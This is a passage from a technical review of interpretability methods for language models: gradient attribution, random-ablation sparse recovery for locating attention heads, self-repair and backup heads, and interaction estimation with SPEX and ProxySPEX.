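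Subsampling found the important components with less computation than patching them one by one, but gradients did better still, both on single pairs of inputs and on sets of up to 120 pairs or so. A backward pass gives an estimate for every component, while a patched run gives only one number for all the components patched in it. Kramár and colleagues still recommend random subsets for large components such as whole layers, where slopes are probably less accurate and there are many inputs to cover. As a safety check, they also set aside the components with the highest gradient estimates and patch random subsets of the rest, to put an upper limit on the effect of anything the gradients missed.

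A few measured responses can also make gradient estimates more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the gradient's error for a component tends to be similar across prompts. If the gradient overestimates a head's effect by 0.3 on a few test prompts, one can subtract 0.3 from the estimates on other prompts. On factual completion in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the measurements alone gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than combining them with gradients. The measurements are worth the extra computation only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more, but they help with the kind of task where the curvature correction did little.

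### Hard choices

The case for measuring responses is stronger when a model makes all-or-nothing choices. In a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE, the router picks the experts with the highest scores. A small change to the scores usually doesn't change which experts are picked, so the slope of the choice is zero except at the points where it flips. The router still receives some gradient, because the model usually multiplies an expert's output by its score, but this gradient contains no information about the experts that were not chosen.

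Suppose a model uses expert 1 when a score s is above zero and expert 2 otherwise, and that switching to expert 1 raises the output by 10. Across inputs, s is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A source that raises s by 0.1 flips the choice for the 5% of inputs where s lies between −0.1 and 0, so the average output rises by 0.5. But the slope of the choice is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average slope across inputs is also zero, and taking more points along the path does not help. The curvature correction fails too, because it assumes a smooth network.

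Measuring responses over many inputs detects this effect. So does patching, but it needs a separate run for each source and input, so a method that changes many sources at once could save computation. That method would have to handle cases where two small changes together flip a choice that neither flips alone. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the studies of gradient error by Kramár, Zhang and their colleagues all used dense models.

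The same problem arises when a model writes a long answer. Each word it picks becomes part of its later input, but the choice is discrete, so ordinary backpropagation does not pass through it. To learn how a component affects the rest of the answer, one has to change the component and let the model continue writing.

### Models without gradients

Although response-based methods do not need gradients, outsiders normally cannot use them on commercial models that are available only through a chat window or a programming interface. Sparse recovery needs a table of internal responses, and outsiders normally cannot change or record the internal units. They can only vary the text and observe the answers.

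That leaves systems where someone can read and overwrite activations but cannot run a backward pass. Software built only for running models may not support one, and a backward pass also needs extra memory to store activations. For anyone who has the weights, this is usually a practical obstacle, because they can load them into software that calculates gradients.

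## What has sparse recovery found inside language models?

When a language model writes out a solution to a maths problem, it chooses discrete words, and backpropagation does not work through those choices. Researchers can still ablate attention heads and count the correct answers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablate many random groups of heads and use sparse recovery to estimate from the results how much each head matters.

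### From random ablations to a list of heads

Their main example is Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. The task is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, of which the model normally solves 78.5%. The search uses 100 of these problems:

1. Pick a random group of heads for each run, so that every head belongs to about the same number of groups.
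2. In each run, set the output of that group's heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on the 100 problems.
3. Fit a Lasso that predicts the accuracy from the list of ablated heads.
4. Keep the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The equation behind the third step is

accuracy in run m ≈ b + x₁Φ₁(m) + … + x₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄(m),

where Φⱼ(m) is 1 if run m ablates head j and 0 if it does not. The constant b estimates the accuracy with every head in place, and xⱼ estimates the change from ablating head j. The equation assumes that these changes add up, and the Lasso assumes that most of them are close to zero.

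For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs and ablated 2% of the heads (about 20) in each. Ablating many more at once would ruin the model's answers completely and hide the differences between heads.

They compared this with two exhaustive searches. Greedy search ablates each head alone, selects the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats this with the selected heads switched off until it has five. This takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. A faster version makes a single pass over the heads and selects the five that do the most damage when removed individually. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the five heads that each search found. "General" is an average over four tests of common sense, reading, science and academic knowledge.

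| Search | Evaluations | GSM8K | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Single pass | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random groups, unbalanced | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Random groups, balanced | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The last row is a better result than usual. Over three random seeds, the balanced method lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 40.6 points, a smaller drop than the single pass produced but far larger than the 6 points lost after ablating five random heads. Ablating the heads also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so they matter beyond the problems used to find them.

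Most of the damage comes from two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15. Ablating only these two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points, and all four searches in the table found both. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already studied these heads in 2024. One tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second, which is good evidence that the method can find heads with a real function.

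The method also found influential heads for writing code, swearing and rhyming, in six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The size of the effect varied a lot. Ablating five heads lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's GSM8K score by 60.5 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on basic Python problems by only 11.7 points. No search found five heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose ablation did much damage to its hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

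In two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced accuracy to about chance on both the hazardous-knowledge test and a test of general academic knowledge that uses the same multiple-choice format. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. A head that looks specific to a capability may therefore be specific to how a test measures it.

### How far to trust the list

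The list is unreliable apart from the strongest heads. Bair and colleagues treated the top heads from the single pass as correct and checked how many the balanced method found. On average, it found a third of the top five with 100 evaluations and 53% with 300.

One likely reason is that 100 runs at 2% ablate each head only about twice. There are 4,950 ways to choose two runs out of 100, so if the 1,024 heads are assigned at random, around 100 pairs of heads end up in exactly the same two runs. If one head in such a pair matters, neither the Lasso nor any other method can identify which one from these runs.

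The single pass is also an imperfect standard, since it shares only three of its five heads with the full greedy search. With 100 problems, one extra mistake changes the accuracy by one percentage point, so the ranking of minor heads depends partly on chance.

The figure of 100 evaluations also leaves out those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads ablated, and keeping the combination whose selected heads do the most damage when ablated. This takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. Someone who already knew good settings would need far fewer, but the best settings differed between models and tasks.

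The effect on general accuracy is small partly because Bair and colleagues removed "universal" heads, which affect almost everything, from the lists. The method found such heads in several models. Ablating one in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths accuracy by 81 points and general accuracy by 38. On GSM8K, the model then often repeated one sentence over and over.

The heads on the list are necessary for the task but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept these heads and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly, which means that much of the computation for the task happens elsewhere in the model.

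### An earlier method based on regression

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, had already used random ablations and regression. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), has a finer resolution but needs far more runs. They divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a single row or column of weights. For each text they analysed, they ran the model 200,000 times, ablating a random 2.5% of the components each time.

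COAR has more runs than components, so it doesn't need to assume sparsity and uses ordinary linear regression instead of the Lasso. It also predicts a margin, the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Because the margin is continuous, it can reflect effects too small to change an answer from right to wrong.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the effect of ablating new random groups. The predicted and measured margins had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-2 on short children's stories, and 0.66 for Phi-2, a larger model from Microsoft, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Based on the squared correlations, a simple sum of effects explains about 72% of the variation for GPT-2 and 44% for Phi-2. Bair and colleagues report no such test and judge their scores by ablating the top five heads.

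Regression can also give different results from ablating components one at a time. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, COAR's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of ablating random groups containing 5% of them, compared with 0.34 for scores from single ablations. COAR used 100,000 runs, so it did not save compute over single ablations. Its scores predict these group effects better because they measure what a component contributes when part of the network is already missing. For the same reason, they measure its contribution in the intact model less directly.

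### Why these scores are not connections

Both methods estimate each component's total effect on the model's output, but not the effect of one component on another, so neither produces the kind of map that Nitzan and colleagues recover.

Suppose that ablating head A lowers performance by 17 points, and ablating head B does too. A might feed B, which feeds the output, so that removing either head breaks the same chain. Or the two heads might feed the output separately. The Lasso would return the same two coefficients in both cases.

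Ablating A and B together could help, since performance would drop by 17 points if they form a chain and by about 34 if they work separately. But if each run ablates 2% of the heads, a given pair is ablated together in only about one run in 2,500. Even a clear result would not show whether A feeds B directly or through other components.

These methods cannot find connections because they record only one number per run, the accuracy or the margin. Nitzan and colleagues recorded the response of every unit, which is easy to do in a language model.

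### A sketch of how to recover connections

One might apply the driving equation to a transformer as follows, though this is an illustration, not an established method. For simplicity, a single number zⱼ describes the output of each component j, for example how far the output points in a chosen direction.

In each run, the experimenter adds a small random push pⱼ(m) to the output of every component, in every layer. They record how much each output changes compared with an undisturbed run on the same text. This change, Δzⱼ(m), includes the component's own push. For a target component i,

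Δzᵢ(m) − pᵢ(m) ≈ Jᵢ₁Δz₁(m) + … + Jᵢ,ᵢ₋₁Δzᵢ₋₁(m).

The left side is the part of the target's change that came from other components. The right side includes only earlier components because a transformer has no loops. This is the same balance equation as before, with the self-decay set to −1. The experimenter can fit a Lasso to these equations for each target, using the same runs for every target.

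Suppose three components form the same chain as before, with couplings of 0.5. In one run, the experimenter pushes both of the first two components by 1. Their outputs change by 1 and 1.5, and the third changes by 0.75. In another run, the pushes are 1 and −1, and the three changes are 1, −0.5 and −0.25. If a and b are the direct effects of the first and second components on the third, then

a + 1.5b = 0.75

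a − 0.5b = −0.25

The only solution is b = 0.5 and a = 0, so the third component receives input from the second and none directly from the first.

Pushing only the early layers and letting the changes spread does not provide enough information, although it would be more convenient. If the experimenter pushes only the first component by 1, the three components change by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Pushing harder multiplies all three changes by the same factor, so every run gives the same equation, a + 0.5b = 0.25. Assuming sparsity makes the problem worse, because L1 minimization selects a = 0.25 and b = 0, which has a smaller sum than the true solution, a = 0 and b = 0.5. It would draw a false connection from the first component.

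The same thing happens on a larger scale if the experimenter pushes only the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. For small pushes, every later response is a combination of the same 12 numbers, so even a million runs give at most 12 independent equations, but a head in the last layer has 132 earlier heads as candidate sources. Larger pushes or a mix of texts would make the responses less alike, but they would also change the slopes from one run to the next.

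Pushing every layer solves this problem but leaves others. A head's output has many dimensions, and a single number misses most of them. If the first component affects the third through a part of the second's output that the chosen number leaves out, the regression will show a direct connection that doesn't exist. An unrecorded neuron causes the same error. And since backpropagation already gives the direct slopes for small pushes, the sketched method would be useful mainly for large changes and all-or-nothing choices, where a linear equation is least likely to hold.

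### What researchers have done instead

No one seems to have published an experiment that uses driven responses and sparse recovery to infer direct connections inside a language model. *Transformer Connectomics* (November 2026) maps connections between attention heads from weights and from correlations, and leaves causal relationships to methods that intervene.

The closest work is *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026). Mohapatra and Bassett chose three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed each head's output up and down by two standard deviations along a fixed direction and measured the response at the later sites. The rest of the model ran as usual, so these responses are total effects, and the study does not solve for direct ones. Even if it did, a map of four sites would leave out most of what lies between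 them.

Their results show that one head's influence on another can depend on the task, which is a difficulty for any map of this kind. Each prompt listed the links in a small graph, such as A → B, B → C and A → C. The instruction was to determine either whether there is a path from A to C through B or whether A links directly to C. In one model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on the third and changed its influence on the second from negative to slightly positive. Runs that mix several tasks could therefore average out connections that are strong in each task separately.

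Researchers have not needed regression to measure direct effects, because they can subtract one layer's output from a later layer's input and recompute only that later layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts did this for pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten GSM8K problems, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction.

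Csordás and colleagues also measured total effects by skipping a layer and letting the change spread through the model. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added to the stream. The direct effects were much more selective, especially on later tokens. A few pairs of layers stood out, and some of them were far apart. This is consistent with sparse direct connections, although a whole layer is a coarse unit and ten problems are a small sample.

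### Are the connections sparse at all?

Almost no connection in a dense model is exactly zero, so "sparse" has to mean that a few connections account for most of the effect. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) tests this for single neurons by keeping a neuron's strongest inputs, replacing the rest with their averages, and checking whether the neuron's total input stays about the same.

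Ordinary models can look far from sparse on whole tasks by a similar standard. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 a string of letters to copy. They ranked the heads by the effect of patching each one, then kept the top heads and froze the rest. They had to keep 61 of the 144 heads to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. By the four-to-one rule, sparse recovery would need about 244 runs to find 61 heads, more than the 144 needed to test every head individually.

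This is consistent with the finding that two heads in Llama account for most of the damage on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues look for heads the model needs even when everything else is working, while Draye and colleagues look for a set of heads that is enough when everything else is frozen. A model can have very few heads of the first kind and still need dozens to do the task. Ranking heads one by one may also miss the smallest set that works, so 61 could be an overestimate.

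Draye and colleagues then trained each model further to make its attention sparse. They added a gate to every link between two tokens in every head, and rewarded the model for closing gates as long as its predictions stayed about as good as before. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of these links, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. Both models' prediction loss rose by only about 0.02 to 0.04.

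After this training, 9 heads were enough for the copying prompt, instead of 61. Circuits for the other tasks had only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens. The connections between features also became simpler. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the influence of features for "large" on the answer "small" ran mostly through five heads, compared with more than forty in the original model.

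These results show that a model can do nearly the same job with far fewer connections, but not that the original model had a sparse circuit, because the extra training changed the weights. If the original spreads one influence over forty heads, a method that looks for the sparsest explanation will misrepresent it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

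One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. Performance on the tasks was preserved when everything outside the circuits was ablated and severely damaged when the circuits were ablated, so the circuits are both necessary and sufficient, unlike the heads that Bair and colleagues found.

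In a weight-sparse model, anyone can read the direct connections from the few nonzero weights, so there is little need for sparse recovery. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of these weights can be understood individually, which is not true of dense models. But the main parts of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

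Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace the models people use. Their value for understanding dense models depends on whether the two work in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do. The bracket circuit averages a signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model did make mistakes on such lists, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones.

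Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other type of mark. A similar edit for a second task worked less well. These early results, from two edits in a four-layer model, show that the models share some information at matching points, but they don't establish that the connections between those points are the same.

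## What happens when the effects of components do not add up?

Sparse recovery treats the effect of ablating several heads as the sum of their separate effects. In a transformer, the components' outputs add up in the residual stream, but later components apply nonlinear functions to that sum, so two changes together can have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects added together.

### Where nonlinearity enters

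Neurons in the MLP blocks are one source of non-additive effects. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and the input minus 1 after that. Two earlier heads each add 1 to the input, so the output is 1. Ablating either head alone lowers the output by 1, but ablating both also lowers it by only 1, although the individual effects sum to 2.

Attention also keeps effects from adding up. Each head uses a softmax function to turn its scores for the available positions into weights that sum to 1. A component that lowers one position's score therefore raises the weights on all the others, by an amount that depends on what other components did to the scores. In mixture-of-experts models, the router's discrete choice of experts is a further cause, because two changes together can switch the choice when neither would alone.

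The least obvious source is normalisation, the rescaling step that divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out its effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final scores. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the correct token's score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution).

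Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss by amplifying the other contributions.

### Nudges and ablations can give different maps

In a smooth nonlinear network, the effects of small changes nearly add up. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that changing a component together with the signals that bypass it has an extra effect, beyond the sum of their separate effects, equal to the product of the two changes and the network's curvature. If both changes become ten times smaller, their separate effects shrink about tenfold, but the extra effect shrinks about a hundredfold. This is why Nitzan and colleagues can use linear equations when their drives are weak.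 However, a map made with weak drives need not predict the effect of an ablation.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They gradually turned down the three "primary" heads that copy the right name to the output, and measured the margin, which is the right name's score minus the wrong one's. Turning the heads down by a quarter lowered the margin by 0.08. If the effect were linear, removing them completely would have lowered it by 0.32, but it fell by only 0.23. As the three heads got weaker, other heads mattered more.

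A head's measured effect also depends on the run in which its output is replaced. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of one of the three heads in a normal run with its output on a prompt with three different names, the margin fell by only 0.29, ranking the head twelfth of 144. When they instead put its normal output into a run on the altered prompt, the margin rose by 2.58, ranking it first.

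Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51, but only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed by a single word, the correlation was 0.996, as expected if the effects of small changes nearly add up. When the prompts are very different, the map is therefore likely to depend heavily on the direction of the test.

### A component and its backup

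In the hardest case for a map, one component can fully replace another. Let a and b be two components with activity 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and let the output be

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two components, a and b, is intact and 0 if both are ablated. Ablating only one of them doesn't change the output. Changing b slightly has no effect either, because the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − a, which is zero while a is intact.

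Now suppose an experimenter ablates each component at random with probability p, independently of the other, and fits a linear regression. With enough runs, the coefficient of a is the average output when a is ablated minus the average output when it is intact. If a is intact, the output is always 1. If a is ablated, the output is 1 unless b is ablated too, which happens with probability p, so the average is 1 − p. The coefficient is therefore

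(1 − p) − 1 = −p,

and the same holds for b. The experimenter chose p, so the experimenter has also set how important the two components appear to be.

Changing p can reverse the ranking of components. Suppose ablating a third component always lowers the output by 0.1, so its coefficient is −0.1 at any p. It looks five times as important as a or b when p is 0.02, but only a fifth as important when p is 0.5. The table compares the backup with two other arrangements.

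| How a and b produce the output | Change from ablating one | Change from ablating both | Coefficient of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Either is enough (backup) | 0 | −1 | −p |
| Both are needed (for example, a chain) | −1 | −1 | −(1 − p) |

At low ablation rates, regression works well for a chain but badly for a backup. With p = 0.02, the fitted equation predicts an output of 0.96 when both backup components are ablated, but the true output is 0. In principle, repeating the experiment at a second rate would distinguish the two cases, because the coefficient grows with p for a backup and shrinks for a chain.

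Bair and colleagues ablated between 1% and 5% of the heads per run in their final settings. If losing both of two interchangeable heads would lower accuracy by 50 points, ablating 2% of heads per run would give each a coefficient of only one point, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. That equals one extra mistake in their 100 maths problems. In a single experiment of 100 runs, the chance that any run ablates both heads is only about 4%, and if none does, the data contain no sign that either head matters.

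### Self-repair in real models

Language models contain partial backups. Wang and colleagues found some in the Mary and John circuit by ablating the primary heads and looking for heads whose effect on the output grew. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda measured it on ordinary text. They compared how much a head contributes directly to the correct token's score with how much the score falls when they ablate that head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

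Many later heads in models of several families and sizes showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add to the residual stream, and so have less to cancel when a head is removed. The neurons that do this vary from prompt to prompt, so a fixed list of backups would be incomplete.

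### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong and colleagues looked for the backups in the Mary and John circuit, where Wang and colleagues had already identified eight. The intact model has a margin of 2.57, and the table shows how far that margin falls.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
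| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Within each group the effects roughly add up, so testing either group alone would not reveal the extra damage.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be found by examining the intact model one component at a time. In the equation above, b has a slope of zero in the intact model, and ablating it has no effect. The same is true of a component with the same activity as b but no connection to the output, so any score based on a component's own activity, slope and ablation effect must be the same for both. The effect of b appears only after a is ablated.

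Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate twice:

1. Ablate each candidate in the intact model and measure how much the predictions change.
2. Ablate the primary heads together.
3. With the primary heads still ablated, ablate each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

With 141 candidates, this takes 283 evaluations, plus one of the intact model. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941. The best standard score from the intact model, a gradient method that Kramár and colleagues designed to handle cancellation, reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the primary heads were removed gave 0.758, so the comparison between the two states matters. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC averaged about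 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The growth in effect therefore depends on which heads are removed and is not a general response to damage.

The method does not need full ablations of the candidates, because gradients can find these backups if they are calculated in the right state. Taking the difference between gradients calculated with and without the primary heads gave 0.938.

A correlational score also did well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the primary heads in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of each component separately, but it weakens the case that ablation is needed to find candidates. Real backups are also not perfectly dormant. As with Xu's clusters, though, heads that are active together need not do the same job. When the eight heads chosen by correlation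 were removed along with the primary heads, the change in the margin differed by an average of 1.79 from the change caused by removing the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads, so co-ablation's match is only moderately better than chance.

The known backups also account for only part of the repair. When Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads, the direct contribution of the eight backups to the margin rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of this second increase probably comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one such head starts to favor the right answer once the primary heads are ablated. They also found that three of the known backups had about the same effect whether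 or not the primary heads were ablated. However, they replaced outputs with those from another prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues replaced them with zeros.

Outside this circuit, the evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker. In twelve further tests, heads whose effect grew more also tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues started from heads that help continue repeated text and used each of several methods to choose ten more to remove. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones in every model, by an average factor of 6.7, but the average factor was 6.9 for the gradient method that had done poorly at finding backups in GPT-2 small. Conditional co-ablation also requires the user to supply the primary heads, and adding four unrelated heads to the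 three correct ones lowered its AUC to 0.74.

### Interaction terms

One can describe how far effects are from adding up with interaction terms. If D is the damage from ablating a set of components, the interaction between a and b is

I(a,b) = D(a,b) − D(a) − D(b).

This is 0 if the effects add. For the backup it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and for the chain it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With three components, there can also be damage that neither the separate effects nor the pairs explain:

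I(a,b,c) = D(a,b,c) − D(a,b) − D(a,c) − D(b,c) + D(a) + D(b) + D(c).

The Möbius expansion expresses the damage from ablating any set of components as the exact sum of their separate effects and all the interactions among them. The number of possible interactions quickly becomes unmanageable. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

Conditional co-ablation avoids measuring each interaction separately. Gong and colleagues prove that removing the primary heads changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all its interactions with them. With three primary heads, each candidate has seven such interactions. Measuring their sum takes two ablations of the candidate, one with the primary heads intact and one with them removed, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

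Interactions can be so large that ablating more heads reduces the model's margin less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit, the margin fell by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads instead lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the margin. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

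Two components can interact without being directly connected. In the first example of this section, two heads feed the same neuron, which needs both. Their interaction is −1, the same as for a chain in which one head feeds the other. A map of interactions can therefore show which components to study together, but researchers need a method such as path patching to find out whether one acts on the other.

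### Recovering a few interactions from random ablations

If only a few interactions are large, sparse recovery can look for them directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for the words of a text. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" express praise only in combination, so a separate score for each word is misleading. The experimenter hides many sets of words and records the model's output each time.

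A Möbius term is hard to estimate from noisy data. The term for five words combines 32 measurements, so its noise is about √32, or 5.7, times that of one measurement. SPEX instead uses a Fourier expansion. Give each component a sign s, which is 1 if it is intact and −1 if it is ablated. The backup example then becomes

y = ¾ + ¼sₐ + ¼s_b − ¼sₐs_b.

With both components intact, the sum is ¾ + ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 1, and with both ablated it is ¾ − ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. If every combination of intact and ablated components is equally likely, the terms are uncorrelated. Each coefficient is then an average over all the runs, so its noise shrinks with more runs. One can convert the result into Möbius terms afterwards.

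SPEX chooses the sets of hidden words so that the Fourier coefficients fall into 256 groups, and the runs give the total of each group. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them. To find which words a large coefficient involves, SPEX repeats the runs after switching each word in a fixed set from hidden to shown or the reverse. This flips the coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of its words. The pattern of flips over about 50 such sets identifies the words, and an error-correcting code, like those used for digital messages, corrects mistakes caused by noise. SPEX does this with three different groupings. For 1,000 words, it needs about 3 × 256 × 50 = 38,400 runs, while there are about 8 trillion possible five-word interactions.

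*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs to predict the model's output equally well. It relies on the finding that when a set of components has a large interaction, its subsets usually do too. For the largest interactions in two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets with one member fewer were also among the largest. ProxySPEX fits a series of decision trees to random runs and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. A tree finds an interaction by splitting the runs on one component and then on another, so it works best when the first split makes a difference on its own. The trees did poorly in simulations where sets with large interactions had no interacting subsets.

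The backup example meets this condition when the experimenter ablates half the components, because a and b then each have their own coefficient of ¼. At an ablation rate of 2%, the first split would reveal almost nothing. High rates thus make backups easier to find, but they can also ruin the model's answers.

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They ablated about half of these heads in each of 5,000 runs, measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those a Lasso chose, for every group of layers and number of heads they tried. Interactions between heads thus contained useful information that the Lasso's separate scores did not capture.

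Interactions made up a larger share of the effects in the last three layers than in earlier ones, especially interactions between heads in the same layer, which cannot be direct connections. The procedure may have created some of these interactions. Butler and colleagues compensated for missing heads by scaling up the combined output of the remaining heads in a layer, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were ablated.

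### When separate effects are enough

Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise and argue that they are not needed to find the few heads that matter most for a task. They compared their Lasso with ProxySPEX on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the five heads that the Lasso found in 300 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, and ablating the five that ProxySPEX found in 500 lowered it by 41.9. The Lasso searched all 1,024 heads. ProxySPEX searched only 96, in layers that include the two heads known to dominate this task, but it had a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used for a search of that size. The comparison shows that estimating each head's effect separately is enough to find two dominant heads, which is much easier than choosing dozens to keep.

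The argument holds even when effects do not add up, as long as ablating a head on its own does clear damage and each run ablates few heads. For example, ablating either of two "universal" heads in Llama 3.1 8B leaves the model with almost no right answers on the maths problems. Ablating both cannot lower accuracy by the sum of the two effects, because accuracy cannot fall below zero, but regression at a low ablation rate can still find both heads.

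Separate scores are less reliable for predicting the effect of combined ablations if the components' effects do not add up. When Bair and colleagues ablated their top five maths heads one after another, the successive losses were 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the effects added up and the Lasso had ranked the heads correctly, each loss would be no larger than the one before, so either the heads interact or the ranking is partly wrong.

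The argument fails for backups, which do no damage when removed on their own. The greedy search that Bair and colleagues used for comparison can find some of them, because it retests all the remaining heads after each removal. Backups may partly explain why removing the five maths heads it found did more damage than removing those from the single pass.

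## What happens when one unit carries many features?

A map of connections is easiest to interpret if each unit represents one feature, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions neurons whose triggers include both academic citations and Korean text. A connection between two such neurons may matter for citations in one sentence and for Korean in another.

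The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron is part of several patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this when each feature is rarely active. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

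### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons store three features. The activations of two neurons define a point in a plane, so each feature can be an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activations are

neuron 1 = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

neuron 2 = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃.

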